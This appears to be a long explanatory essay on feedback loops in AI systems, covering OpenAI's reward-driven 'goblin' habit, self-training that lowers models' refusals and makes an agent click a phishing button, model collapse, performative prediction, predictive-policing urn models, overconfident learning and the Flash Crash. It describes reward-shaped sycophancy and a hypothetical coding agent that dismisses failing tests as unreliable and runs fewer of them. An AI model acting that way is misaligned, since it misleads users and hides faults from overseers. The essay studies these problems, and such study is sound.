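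Training on generated data doesn't always enlarge a bias. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024), a study of image classifiers, found that the change in bias depended on the dataset, the type of classifier and the quality of the image generator. However, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that generated data over-represent common patterns and that this effect compounds with each round.

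### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause of one such habit. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, the company found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming because both words were still uncommon.

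Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most of them came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as the average response without that personality.

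Playful instructions could explain some of this difference. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared answers the model gave to the same tasks during training, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words. This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, so it can't be used to work out how fast the habit should have grown.

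The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread beyond them. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. For example, if the rate tripled from 1% to 3% in Nerdy answers, it might also triple from 0.01% to 0.03% in the others. OpenAI concludes that the model carried over what it had learned in one setting to the rest of its behaviour, and describes a loop of five steps:

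1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain an unusual word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it sees.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

OpenAI has good evidence for the first three steps, since it measured both how much the reward favored creature words and how much their use rose during training. For the fourth, it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", as well as overuse of "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". The fifth step is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't report how much these examples added to the habit.

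GPT-5.5 doesn't settle whether training on a model's old answers enlarged the bias. It never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the old reward may have acted on it directly. The spread to other settings doesn't settle the question either, because it happened during reinforcement learning and doesn't require reusing old answers. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could train two otherwise identical models, one with the creature examples in its fine-tuning data and one without.

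OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already learned the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to limit mentions of goblins. These mentions are harmless and easy to count, but a habit without a telltale word, such as sounding slightly too certain, could spread the same way and would be much harder to trace.

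### Self-training that wears away caution

A model can also get worse in ways that its training data don't show. Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model sets itself coding problems and solves them, with no examples from people. A program checks each answer by running the code. The model receives one reward for setting problems of a useful difficulty and another for solving them correctly.

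The method improved the models' skills. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which has 7 billion parameters, went from 54.0% to 72.6% on a set of mathematics problems. But all four models in the study became less safe on each of three general tests of harmful requests, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. On HarmBench, a set of 400 such requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. Its refusal rate for requests for malicious code fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two of the models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

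The researchers examined the problems and solutions the model had produced and found ordinary coding tasks with nothing openly harmful in them. Training on these tasks could still have reduced safety in two ways. In amplification, a slightly less cautious model would produce data that made the next version less cautious still. In gradual forgetting, each round of coding practice would wear away some of the model's earlier safety training, regardless of who wrote the problems. Either process could produce the same slow decline.

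One of their experiments helps tell these apart. They collected all the correctly solved problems from the self-training run and trained the original Qwen2.5-7B-Coder to imitate them. This model learned from a fixed set of examples rather than its own new outputs, but its share of safe responses still fell to 52.25%, a loss of about 18 points, compared with 7 in the self-training run. If the loop had caused most of the damage, removing it should have reduced the loss.

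The experiment shows that the loop wasn't necessary, but the loop may still have contributed, because the experiment also replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, which may change a model more. Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to improve at a task is a main cause, and they cite earlier findings that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less safe. Gradual forgetting fits the evidence better than amplification. A stronger test would train one copy of the model on problems it wrote itself and another on the same number of problems written by people, using the same training method for both.

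A short round of further training also recovered much of the loss in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Self-training had lowered its HarmBench score from 64.0% to 59.5%, and training on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen for safety raised it to 62.75%. This repair needed data from outside the self-training loop.

Agents that act on a computer may appear less safe after training partly because they have become more skilled. Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which practises on tasks that another model makes steadily harder. After training, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases, up from 39.5%. In one case, the untrained agent got stuck on a phishing page before it reached the dangerous button, while the trained agent was able to continue and clicked it. But the trained agent was also less cautious. It agreed to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, which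 the untrained agent had refused to do.

### How rare things disappear

Even without selection, a model that trains on its own outputs can degrade by chance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known early demonstration of this kind of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In their account, the model first loses rare cases (early collapse), and later its outputs become so uniform that they hardly resemble the original data (late collapse).

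Suppose a model learns from 1,000 examples, and one of them mentions a rare disease. The model learns the frequencies perfectly and generates 1,000 new examples for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn that the disease exists, and neither can any model after it. Chance can also make the disease more common for a while, but once its share reaches zero, it can't recover. Other rare cases disappear the same way, until in theory every output is identical.

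Shumailov and colleagues identify limited samples as the main cause, but they name two others. A model may be too simple to represent its data, or the training procedure may fit the model to the data imperfectly. Each new model can inherit its predecessor's errors and add some of its own.

One test of this idea on text began with OPT-125m, a small language model, which was trained further on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every block of that text, and the next model trained on these continuations instead of the originals. Later models, trained the same way, still learned part of the task but did worse than the first. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model trained on generated text produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each new training set included a random 10% of the original data, performance dropped only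 slightly, though those models also trained for twice as long.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which may have made the damage worse, since Taori and Hashimoto found it much less stable than random sampling. Discouraging the models from repeating themselves didn't help and made their predictions considerably worse.

### Keeping the original data

In these experiments, each model's outputs replaced most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers are more likely to add new data to what they already have. They compared the two approaches mathematically using linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. If the first model has an error of E, the expected error after n rounds is

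- n × E if new data replace the old
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E if the developer keeps everything

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original if each new batch replaces the old data, but only 1.55 times if all the data is kept. By round n, the newest batch is only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the model 1/n as much. The formula measures squared error, so that noise adds only 1/n² as much to the total.

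Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories for five rounds. The models got worse when each round's generated stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed the same or improved when the researchers kept all the stories. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the collection grew by the same amount but contained only generated stories, so having more data didn't fully explain the improvement. With pictures of faces, keeping all the data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. *Collapse or Thrive*, a later paper, confirmed in three more settings that replacing all the real data leads to collapse.

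Keeping the original data protects less against a biased selector than against random errors, because random errors partly cancel while a selector's preference shifts the data in the same direction every time. In the same linear model, suppose selection adds a constant shift to each batch of generated data. Successive rounds then contribute 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of that shift. The total grows slowly but without limit if keeping the original data is the only safeguard, reaching 1.9 times the shift after ten rounds and 4.2 times after a hundred.

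Even a bounded error can be a serious loss. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed only if its error keeps growing, whereas *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. In the linear example, training on ten batches of real data would reduce the original error to roughly a tenth. The model trained on one real batch and nine generated ones has 1.55 times the original error, about 15 times the error it would have had with ten real batches.

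This difference in definition explains much of the disagreement about how serious collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. By contrast, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when generated data replace all the real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can stop improving without degrading severely.

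An average score may also hide the damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that repeated training on generated examples could strengthen skills a model was already good at while weakening those it was bad at.

### Fresh data and old data

Developers can also keep adding real data. Hardt analyses this case for language models, assuming unlimited data and no selection, which removes chance losses and the selector's preference. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real data, the model's distance from the real data is multiplied by λ every round. When half the data are real, about 0.1% of the original distance remains after ten rounds. With no real data, the model does not change, so it keeps any bias it began with but does not amplify it.

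Keeping all the old data makes this correction much slower. Suppose the developer starts with one batch from a biased source and adds a batch of the same size each round, half real and half generated. By Hardt's formula, 34% of the original error remains after ten rounds and about 11% after a hundred. Keeping old data protects a model from chance losses, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed, but it also preserves any errors in those data.

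That matters more when the world changes. The bread shop's sales records from before the office opened accurately show that customers wanted 100 loaves a day. If the developer mixed those records into every update to keep the agent's learning stable, they would hold its estimate below the 120 loaves that customers want now, and only new outside data could correct it.

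## How an agent's actions distort the evidence it learns from

New data can correct an agent only if the agent's own actions haven't shaped those data. An agent's actions can determine which events it sees, as in the bread shop, where its orders limited the sales the till could record. They can also change how people behave, or produce poor results that the agent attributes to the wrong cause. Researchers have built a simple mathematical model of each problem, but they designed these models for police software, lenders and overconfident people, so each one fits AI agents only in part.

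### Crimes that only a patrol can find

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where police should patrol. Residents reported some of those crimes, and officers discovered others, which they could do only where they were patrolling. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this feedback with an urn model, in which drawing a ball of one colour can add more balls of that colour.

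Suppose a town has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn starts with a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day goes as follows:

1. The software draws a ball at random and puts it back. A red ball sends the officer to A, and a black ball sends the officer to B.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
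3. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds a ball of that district's colour.

The share of red balls is therefore both the software's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. Ensign and colleagues want police to be allocated in proportion to each district's crime. Their assumptions favour the software, because the officer finds crime at the true rate in both districts and records it without prejudice.

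If the two districts have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols. But a district with 60% of the balls gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new records. Nothing pulls its share back towards 50%, so the loop gain is exactly 1. Chance moves the share up and down, but less and less as the urn fills and each new ball counts for less. The share eventually settles at a value that depends on luck and on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A will usually end up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols, even though the districts have the same crime rate.

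Now suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If the urn starts evenly split, 52.4% of the first new records come from B, which is correct. But once B receives 52.4% of the patrols, it supplies 54.8% of the new records, because B now has more visits as well as more crime, and the difference in crime is counted twice. Ensign and colleagues show that the share of visits going to B approaches 100% in the long run, however small the difference in crime rates.

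The long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear, however. Under this rule, the ratio of black balls to red ones grows only as the eleventh root of the number of black balls. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share typically reaches 60% when there are about 14,400 balls. One officer would take roughly 370 years to reach that total.

Old records slow the runaway because they make each new one less important. Discarding old records helps software keep up with outside drift but removes that protection. PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles police used at the time, gave old crimes less weight. To imitate this, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1% per round. They simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using past police records and estimates of drug use. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols.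 Over 1,000 simulated days, its share approached 100%.

### What residents' reports can and can't fix

Residents can report a crime wherever the officer happens to be, so their reports are outside data. Let w be the weight the software gives to reports, and 1 − w the weight it gives to the officer's discoveries. If x is the share of patrols that go to A, the new records arrive in these proportions:

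- from A: (1 − w) × (A's crime rate) × x + w × (A's crime rate)
- from B: (1 − w) × (B's crime rate) × (1 − x) + w × (B's crime rate)

The split settles when A's share of new records equals x. Solving for x gives the long-run percentage of patrols that go to B, the district with more crime:

| Weight of residents' reports | Crime rates of 10% and 11% | Crime rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
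| 10% | 62.4 | 91.1 |
| 50% | 53.6 | 73.2 |
| 90% | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| 100% (the correct split) | 52.4 | 66.7 |

Even a small weight on reports stops the runaway, but the remaining error can be large. It is smallest when the districts have nearly equal crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues point out that predictive policing is least useful in that case. The calculation also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols don't affect reporting. Real reporting varies by area and type of crime, so reports may add errors of their own.

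A better correction accounts for how often the officer visits each district. When the officer finds a crime, the software draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two balls have different colours. Suppose 90% of the balls are red. The software then keeps 10% of the crimes found in A and 90% of those found in B. New records from A arrive at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × (A's crime rate), and those from B at 0.1 × 0.9 × (B's crime rate). The first two factors multiply to 0.09 in both districts, so any difference between the two rates comes from the difference in crime. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give more weight to people the survey was less likely to reach.

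This correction filters only what goes into the software, so a police force could apply it without access to the program's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it by simulating a year of PredPol 300 times. The split fluctuated around the correct value with the filter, whereas without it the split varied widely between runs and did not settle at that value. Some of the remaining fluctuation probably arises because the filter discards so much data, which amounts to 82% of the officer's discoveries when the split is 90:10 and crime rates are equal.

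These results all come from theory and simulation, and the model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, the officer will find less of it in the district with more patrols, which would weaken the runaway feedback.

### An agent that counts its successes

An AI agent has the same problem if it learns only about the options it tries. Suppose a research agent has two equally good search tools and chooses between them based on how often each appears in its stored successes. The tool it uses more often will collect more successes, just as the district with more patrols has more recorded crimes. Dividing successes by attempts would remove this bias, but an agent that saves only its successes, as some did in the earlier memory experiments, doesn't know how many attempts it made. So a filter that keeps faulty examples out of memory can also remove the records the agent needs to compare its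 tools fairly.

Most agents don't choose at random in proportion to their records, as the officer does, and this can make the problem worse. The officer keeps visiting the less favoured district for a long time, but an agent that always picks the tool with the better record may drop the other after a few unlucky results. Reweighting can't help then, because there are no new results to reweight. But a language model also has some information about tools from its original training, and it can read their documentation. Like residents' reports, this information doesn't depend on which tool the agent has been using, though it may be out of date.

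### Predictions that change what they predict

The officer's choices affect which crimes the software learns about, but in the urn model they don't change the crime rate. In other cases, a prediction changes the outcome itself. If a bank expects an applicant to default on a loan, it may charge more interest, which can make the applicant more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions *performative*.

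They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data people produce once that model is in use. Ordinary statistics assumes that the data come from the same source whichever model the developer chooses. Here, every model has its own D(θ). The usual response is to retrain repeatedly:

θ(t+1) = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back, which means that no other model has a lower loss on that data. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

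*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains why an optimal model is much harder to find than a stable one. A developer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once on data gathered while it is in use, but confirming that it is optimal would require knowing how people would respond to every alternative model.

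### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Each of these quantities is a rate of change:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change by one unit.
- γ is the least that the slope of the loss changes when the settings change by one unit. A large γ means that the data clearly favour one model over its neighbours.

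The condition comes from comparing two models whose settings are one unit apart. The data they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βε. The best settings are where the slope is zero, and moving the settings by one unit changes the slope by at least γ, so the best settings for the two sets of data are at most βε/γ apart. If this is less than 1, each retraining brings the two models closer together. The same is true of any two starting models, so they all end up at the same point. βε/γ is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain.

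The simplest case is a bank that predicts one default rate for a group of similar borrowers and sets their interest accordingly. Suppose μ percent would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds a percentage points to the real default rate. A model retrained on the results will predict

θ(t+1) = μ + aθ(t)

This is the loop-gain rule again, with a as the gain and μ as the fresh error. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In this example, ε is a.

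If μ is 6 and the first model learns from records made when everyone paid the lowest rate, it predicts that 6% will default. With a = 0.5, retraining raises the prediction to 9%, then 10.5%, and it settles at μ/(1 − a), or 12%. With a = 1.1, the prediction rises to 12.6%, then 19.9%, and passes 100% at the tenth retraining. The formula for the final value gives −60%, which is impossible, so no stable prediction exists. A real bank would presumably stop lending to the group long before everyone in it defaulted.

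Retraining can also make a model alternate between two predictions indefinitely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes hospitals that predict which patients are likely to return soon after discharge and give those patients extra care. Suppose 30% of a group would return without extra care and 10% with it, and the hospital gives extra care when the predicted risk is above 20%. The first model predicts 30%, the patients get extra care, and only 10% return. The retrained model predicts 10%, the hospital withdraws the extra care, and 30% return again. No prediction is stable, because a small change that moves the prediction across the 20% threshold greatly changes how many patients return. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example to show why the data must respond gradually to predictions. The first model was more useful because it led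 the hospital to give extra care, though its prediction looked badly wrong afterwards.

"Performative Prediction" tested retraining in a simulation based on the financial records of 18,357 people. Borrowers could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of credit lines they had open, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly but failed to settle when they responded strongly. Only one of the sensitivities tested, 0.01, met the theorem's condition for guaranteeing that retraining settles. A second method, which adjusted the model one small step at a time, also settled when borrowers responded weakly, even though none of the tests met its stricter condition. Retraining may well settle, then, even when the theory can't guarantee it.

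### Accurate predictions that do harm

When a = 0.5, the bank ends up with a model that predicts 12% of borrowers will default, and 12% do, so comparing the two would reveal no error. Yet only 6% would have defaulted at the lowest interest rate, so the bank's response to its own predictions has doubled the number of defaults. Further retraining won't reveal this, because all the recent data come from borrowers who were paying the higher rate.

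Suppose the bank instead used a model that predicted no defaults, and so charged everyone the lowest rate. The model would be wrong about the 6% who still defaulted, but its average squared error would be 0.06, compared with 0.106 for the stable model. In this example, it is the performatively optimal model. Its error is lower because charging the lowest rate causes fewer of the defaults that are hard to predict.

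Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when a model's predictions only weakly affect the data and the loss has a clear minimum. The two models' settings differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how quickly the loss can change with the data. But even a small difference in settings can matter greatly to the people affected. In the bank example, the two models' predictions of borrowers' risk differ by only 12 percentage points, yet one model causes twice as many defaults as the other.

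The optimal model isn't always better than the stable one for the people it affects, either. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with biased coins whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of heads when the forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.3 points. A second kind of coin is biased towards tails in the same way. The stable forecast for the first coin is 64.3%, which matches the real chance. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the real chance is then only 67.5%. The exaggerated forecast has a slightly lower average error, 0.225 instead of 0.230, because it makes the coins more predictable. If the forecasts were about people, a developer who sought the most accurate model could end up making their behaviour more extreme.

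The most serious self-fulfilling predictions may be medical. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a patient is likely to die. A prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the death goes into the records as evidence that the prediction was right.

### Stronger loops and slower responses

The original theory assumes that people respond only to the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on earlier conditions too. In one of their examples, the next outcome is

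1 + ε × (current outcome) + ε × (current prediction)

After retraining, the prediction equals the current outcome, so each round multiplies an error by 2ε. Retraining therefore fails if ε is above 0.5, although the original condition would allow any value below 1. With ε = 0.6, an error would shrink by 40% each round if people responded only to the current model, but it grows by 20% when past outcomes also matter. A test that measures only how people respond to a new model could therefore make a loop look safe when its errors would keep growing.

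Brown and colleagues also consider groups that learn about a new model at different speeds. The developer can keep each model in use until every group has caught up before retraining. This takes about as many rounds of use to settle as retraining after every round, but fewer retrainings.

A developer can also weaken the loop by penalising large predictions. Hardt shows that a penalty of strength δ changes the bank's rule to

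θ(t+1) = (μ + aθ(t)) / (1 + δ)

With a = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, the gain falls from 1.1 to 0.73, and the prediction settles at 15%. But 22.5% of borrowers then default, so the penalty stops the runaway by making the model underestimate the risk. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty makes retraining settle on what he calls the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. The model recovers the pattern of this signal but not its size. This is enough to rank items correctly if the model affects them all equally.

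Retraining can settle on an unfair order when predictions affect some videos more than others. Suppose two videos are equally good, but predictions strongly affect how long people watch the first (a gain of 0.9) and only weakly affect how long they watch the second (0.1). Without a penalty, the first video's predicted watch time ends up nine times as high as the second's. A penalty of δ = 1 reduces the ratio to about 1.7.

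Testing a model on a small group first may not reveal the feedback loop. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the worst case, the people in a sample behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite. In its example, a company tests a navigation app in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. If the app forecasts that a street will be quiet, a few hundred test users can all take it without proving the forecast wrong, but a million users can't. The paper also proves limits on how wrong a model can be about the wider population. These limits become looser as the predictions change more people's behaviour, so an organisation that uses a model to change the world learns less reliably from the results. The paper illustrates this with German records of unemployed people, where a high predicted risk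 of long-term unemployment can lead to job training that lowers the risk.

Each version of an AI agent helps produce the next version's training data, which is the central feature of this theory. Perdomo and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is a case of performative prediction, because how an agent acts determines which situations it meets. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the theory to language-model systems that learn from their own use, and examines how certain a developer can be about each version and about the state that successive versions are approaching.

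The condition ε < γ/β is harder to apply to agents. It requires a loss with a single clear minimum, but a neural network can usually reach the same performance with many different weights, so it has no useful γ. The way users and other software respond to an agent also depends on what earlier versions did, as in the model of Brown and colleagues. So the theory explains what makes a loop stronger, but a developer can't use this condition to calculate whether a particular agent is safe and would have to measure the loop gain instead.

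### Blaming the surroundings

An agent can go wrong even when it sees every result and its surroundings never change. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who overestimate their own ability and never question the estimate. When results are disappointing, they conclude that something else must be worse than they thought.

One of their examples is a manager who has to decide how much work to leave to a team. In a simple version, the results depend on

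the manager's ability + the team's ability − the loss from delegating the wrong amount + chance

The better the team, the more work the manager should delegate. To keep the arithmetic simple, the manager's and the team's true abilities are both zero, and delegation is measured on the same scale, so the right amount is also zero. The manager is certain that their own ability is Δ, which is too high, but otherwise learns from the results in a statistically correct way. The manager underestimates the team by x, and the loss from delegating the wrong amount is c times the square of the error in delegation.

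Suppose first that the manager can't change the team's workload, which happens to be right. Average results are zero, lower than the manager expected. The manager concludes that the team is weak and has too much work for its ability. This explanation fits the results when Δ − x − c·x² = 0. If Δ = 0.1 and c = 2, then x = 0.085. The manager is wrong about the team, but the results are as good as before.

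Now suppose the manager can act on this belief and gives the team less to do. The team was as good as ever, so the results really do get worse, by c·x². The manager is sure that the new division of work is right and takes the poor results as further evidence against the team. If the manager waits for results to average out before each change, the estimate of the team is too low by 0.085, then 0.113, 0.125 and 0.131. It stops falling when the manager's expectation, Δ − x, equals the actual average, −c·x². Rearranging gives

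x = Δ + c·x²

With Δ = 0.1 and c = 2, the final error is 0.138, since 0.1 + 2 × 0.138² is about 0.138. The error levels off because the loop gain near the end, 2cx, is about 0.55, which is below 1. Being able to act on what they learned has made the manager's beliefs less accurate and the results worse.

The error is larger when good decisions matter more. The final error is 0.113 when c is 1 and 0.167 when c is 2.4. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. A mistake in delegation causes a larger loss when c is high, and the manager blames the team for the extra loss too.

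The proof requires that a small increase in the delegation mistake never increases the loss by more than the same amount. With c = 2, the quadratic loss meets this requirement only while mistakes are below 0.25, so the example fits the theory only if the loss curve becomes less steep before that point. If it doesn't, the equation has a second solution at x = 0.362, and a manager who began by underestimating the team by more than that would keep lowering their opinion without limit. If c were above 2.5, the equation would have no solution, and even a manager who began with the right opinion would keep lowering it without limit.

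### Why the manager never finds out

At the final error of 0.138, average results are exactly what the manager expects. Heidhues and colleagues show that the remaining variation also looks just like chance, so the manager could collect data forever and find no sign of a mistake. Varying the amount of delegated work would expose the problem because, given more work, the team would do better than the manager predicts. But a manager who is sure the current amount is right has little reason to change it.

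Underestimating oneself does less damage, because the feedback then opposes the error instead of reinforcing it. A manager who underestimates their own ability by 0.1 gets better results than expected and gives the team too much credit for them. The manager then delegates too much, and the resulting losses lower the inflated estimate of the team. With c = 2, that estimate ends up only 0.085 too high, and the loss in results is 0.015, compared with 0.038 for the overconfident manager.

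Overconfidence can even be harmless if only total ability matters. Suppose the best choice of how hard the manager should work depends on the combined ability of manager and team. The manager gives the team too little credit but still learns the correct total from the results, and so chooses the right level of effort.

Heidhues and colleagues also predict that an overconfident person who blames the surroundings may come to think a good task is hopeless and leave it for a worse one. People usually expect overconfidence to have the opposite effect, making someone stick with a task for too long. If the new task also depends on ability, the same thing can happen again.

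*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* tested the theory on people in a laboratory. Overconfident participants formed increasingly wrong beliefs about their situation, as the theory predicts. Letting them experiment and collect new information did not improve their beliefs and sometimes made them worse. AI agents may not make the same mistake.

### When an agent has a wrong model of the world

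An agent can become overconfident when its surroundings change, even if the agent itself does not. In the earlier experiment with altered tools, models' scores fell by about 14%, so an agent that still relied on its old success rate would overestimate what it could now do. Suppose a coding agent assumes its edits to a program are correct and concludes that the failing tests are unreliable. It runs fewer tests, misses more faults and then sees more failures, which it also blames on unreliable tests. This is a form of the manager's mistake that starts when outside drift leaves the agent poorly matched to its environment.

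Unlike the manager, who can never revise the mistaken belief, an agent may hold its belief as a line in its instructions that a developer can correct in a minute. An agent may also lower its opinion of its own work when it reads a record of its failures. And a language model doesn't update its beliefs by exact statistical rules, and may not keep separate estimates of its own ability and the difficulty of its surroundings. The theory shows how an agent could become trapped in this way, but not how often it happens.

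Economists call the manager's final state a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The manager's action is the best one given a belief, and the belief is the best explanation of the action's results among those the manager will consider. The true explanation isn't among them. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) develops ways to calculate such states for agents that make long series of decisions. Excluding the truth may not be necessary for errors to last, since *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) studies cases where they do even though the learner's model allows for it.

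*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) applies the idea to language models. One of its examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. If a model can't represent the difference between an answer that users approve of and one that is correct, it treats a user's approval as evidence that its answer was correct, even when it has agreed with a mistake. More feedback of the same kind only strengthens the habit. Xu and colleagues conclude that changing rewards may not be enough, and that developers should also change which explanations a model can consider.

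Researchers tested six families of models and found that safe behaviour occurred only within narrow ranges of reward, as their theory predicted. They take this as strong confirmation, but it is weaker evidence about what the models believe. Training could produce the same behaviour by reinforcing whatever earned approval, even if the model had no belief about what approval means. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give a model clear evidence that approval and correctness differ, leave its rewards unchanged, and see whether it still agreed with users who were wrong.

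## How an amplified error becomes a large failure

An amplified error can still be minor. At the bread shop, the loop doubles the agent's error, but the owner loses only some sales and could soon recover by ordering more. How much harm an error causes depends on how quickly people can stop it, whether they can undo its effects, how many agents share the fault and what else relies on the agents' work.

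### From error to harm

Suppose an agent's error grows by 10% every round, and its operators need an hour to notice and stop it. If a round takes a day, they stop it before the error has grown at all. If a round takes a minute, the error grows for 60 rounds and ends up about 300 times as large. If they stopped it in 30 minutes instead, the error would be about 17 times as large. If the agent repeated the same error every minute without amplifying it, responding in half the time would only halve the total damage. Speed of response therefore matters much more when the agent amplifies an error than when it repeats one.

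Some damage remains after the agent has stopped. Syed and colleagues note that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent with access to a bank account or a hospital's systems can act on the same mistake in ways that are hard to reverse. Using their own judgement rather than measurements, the reviewers sort uses of agents into four levels of risk. Healthcare and critical infrastructure are at the top because harm there may be permanent. Releasing software and managing financial accounts are one level lower because people can usually recover from the damage.

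A loop gain below 1 makes an error fade, but it doesn't undo harm the error has already done. In one invented example, an agent deletes files still in use because their names match the word "old". Even if the agent never does this again, the files are lost unless someone has a backup.

When many agents share a fault, people also lose their alternatives. If one shop runs out of bread, its customers can buy it at the next one, unless the same agent ordered too little there as well. Buying agents from different companies may help less than it seems. In the earlier experiment with altered tools, the same changes lowered the scores of two rival companies' models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by almost the same amount, although the two may have failed on different tasks.

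When systems depend on each other, an error in one becomes input drift for the next. Suppose the bakery that supplies the shop also has an agent, which takes falling orders as a sign that people want less bread. The bakery sells an oven on the agent's advice. If the shop's agent later corrects its estimate, the bakery can't supply the extra loaves, and the shop goes on selling too few. Testing either agent alone would not have revealed this problem.

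### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account at length and adds an analysis of the trading records. The two sources aren't fully independent, because the official account drew on an early version of the paper.

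At 2:32 p.m., with the market already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program's rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how soon it would finish.

High-speed traders and other buyers absorbed the sales at first, but the high-speed traders soon began to sell too, which added to the volume. CNNMoney (2010), citing the official findings, reported that the program sent more sell orders as volume rose.

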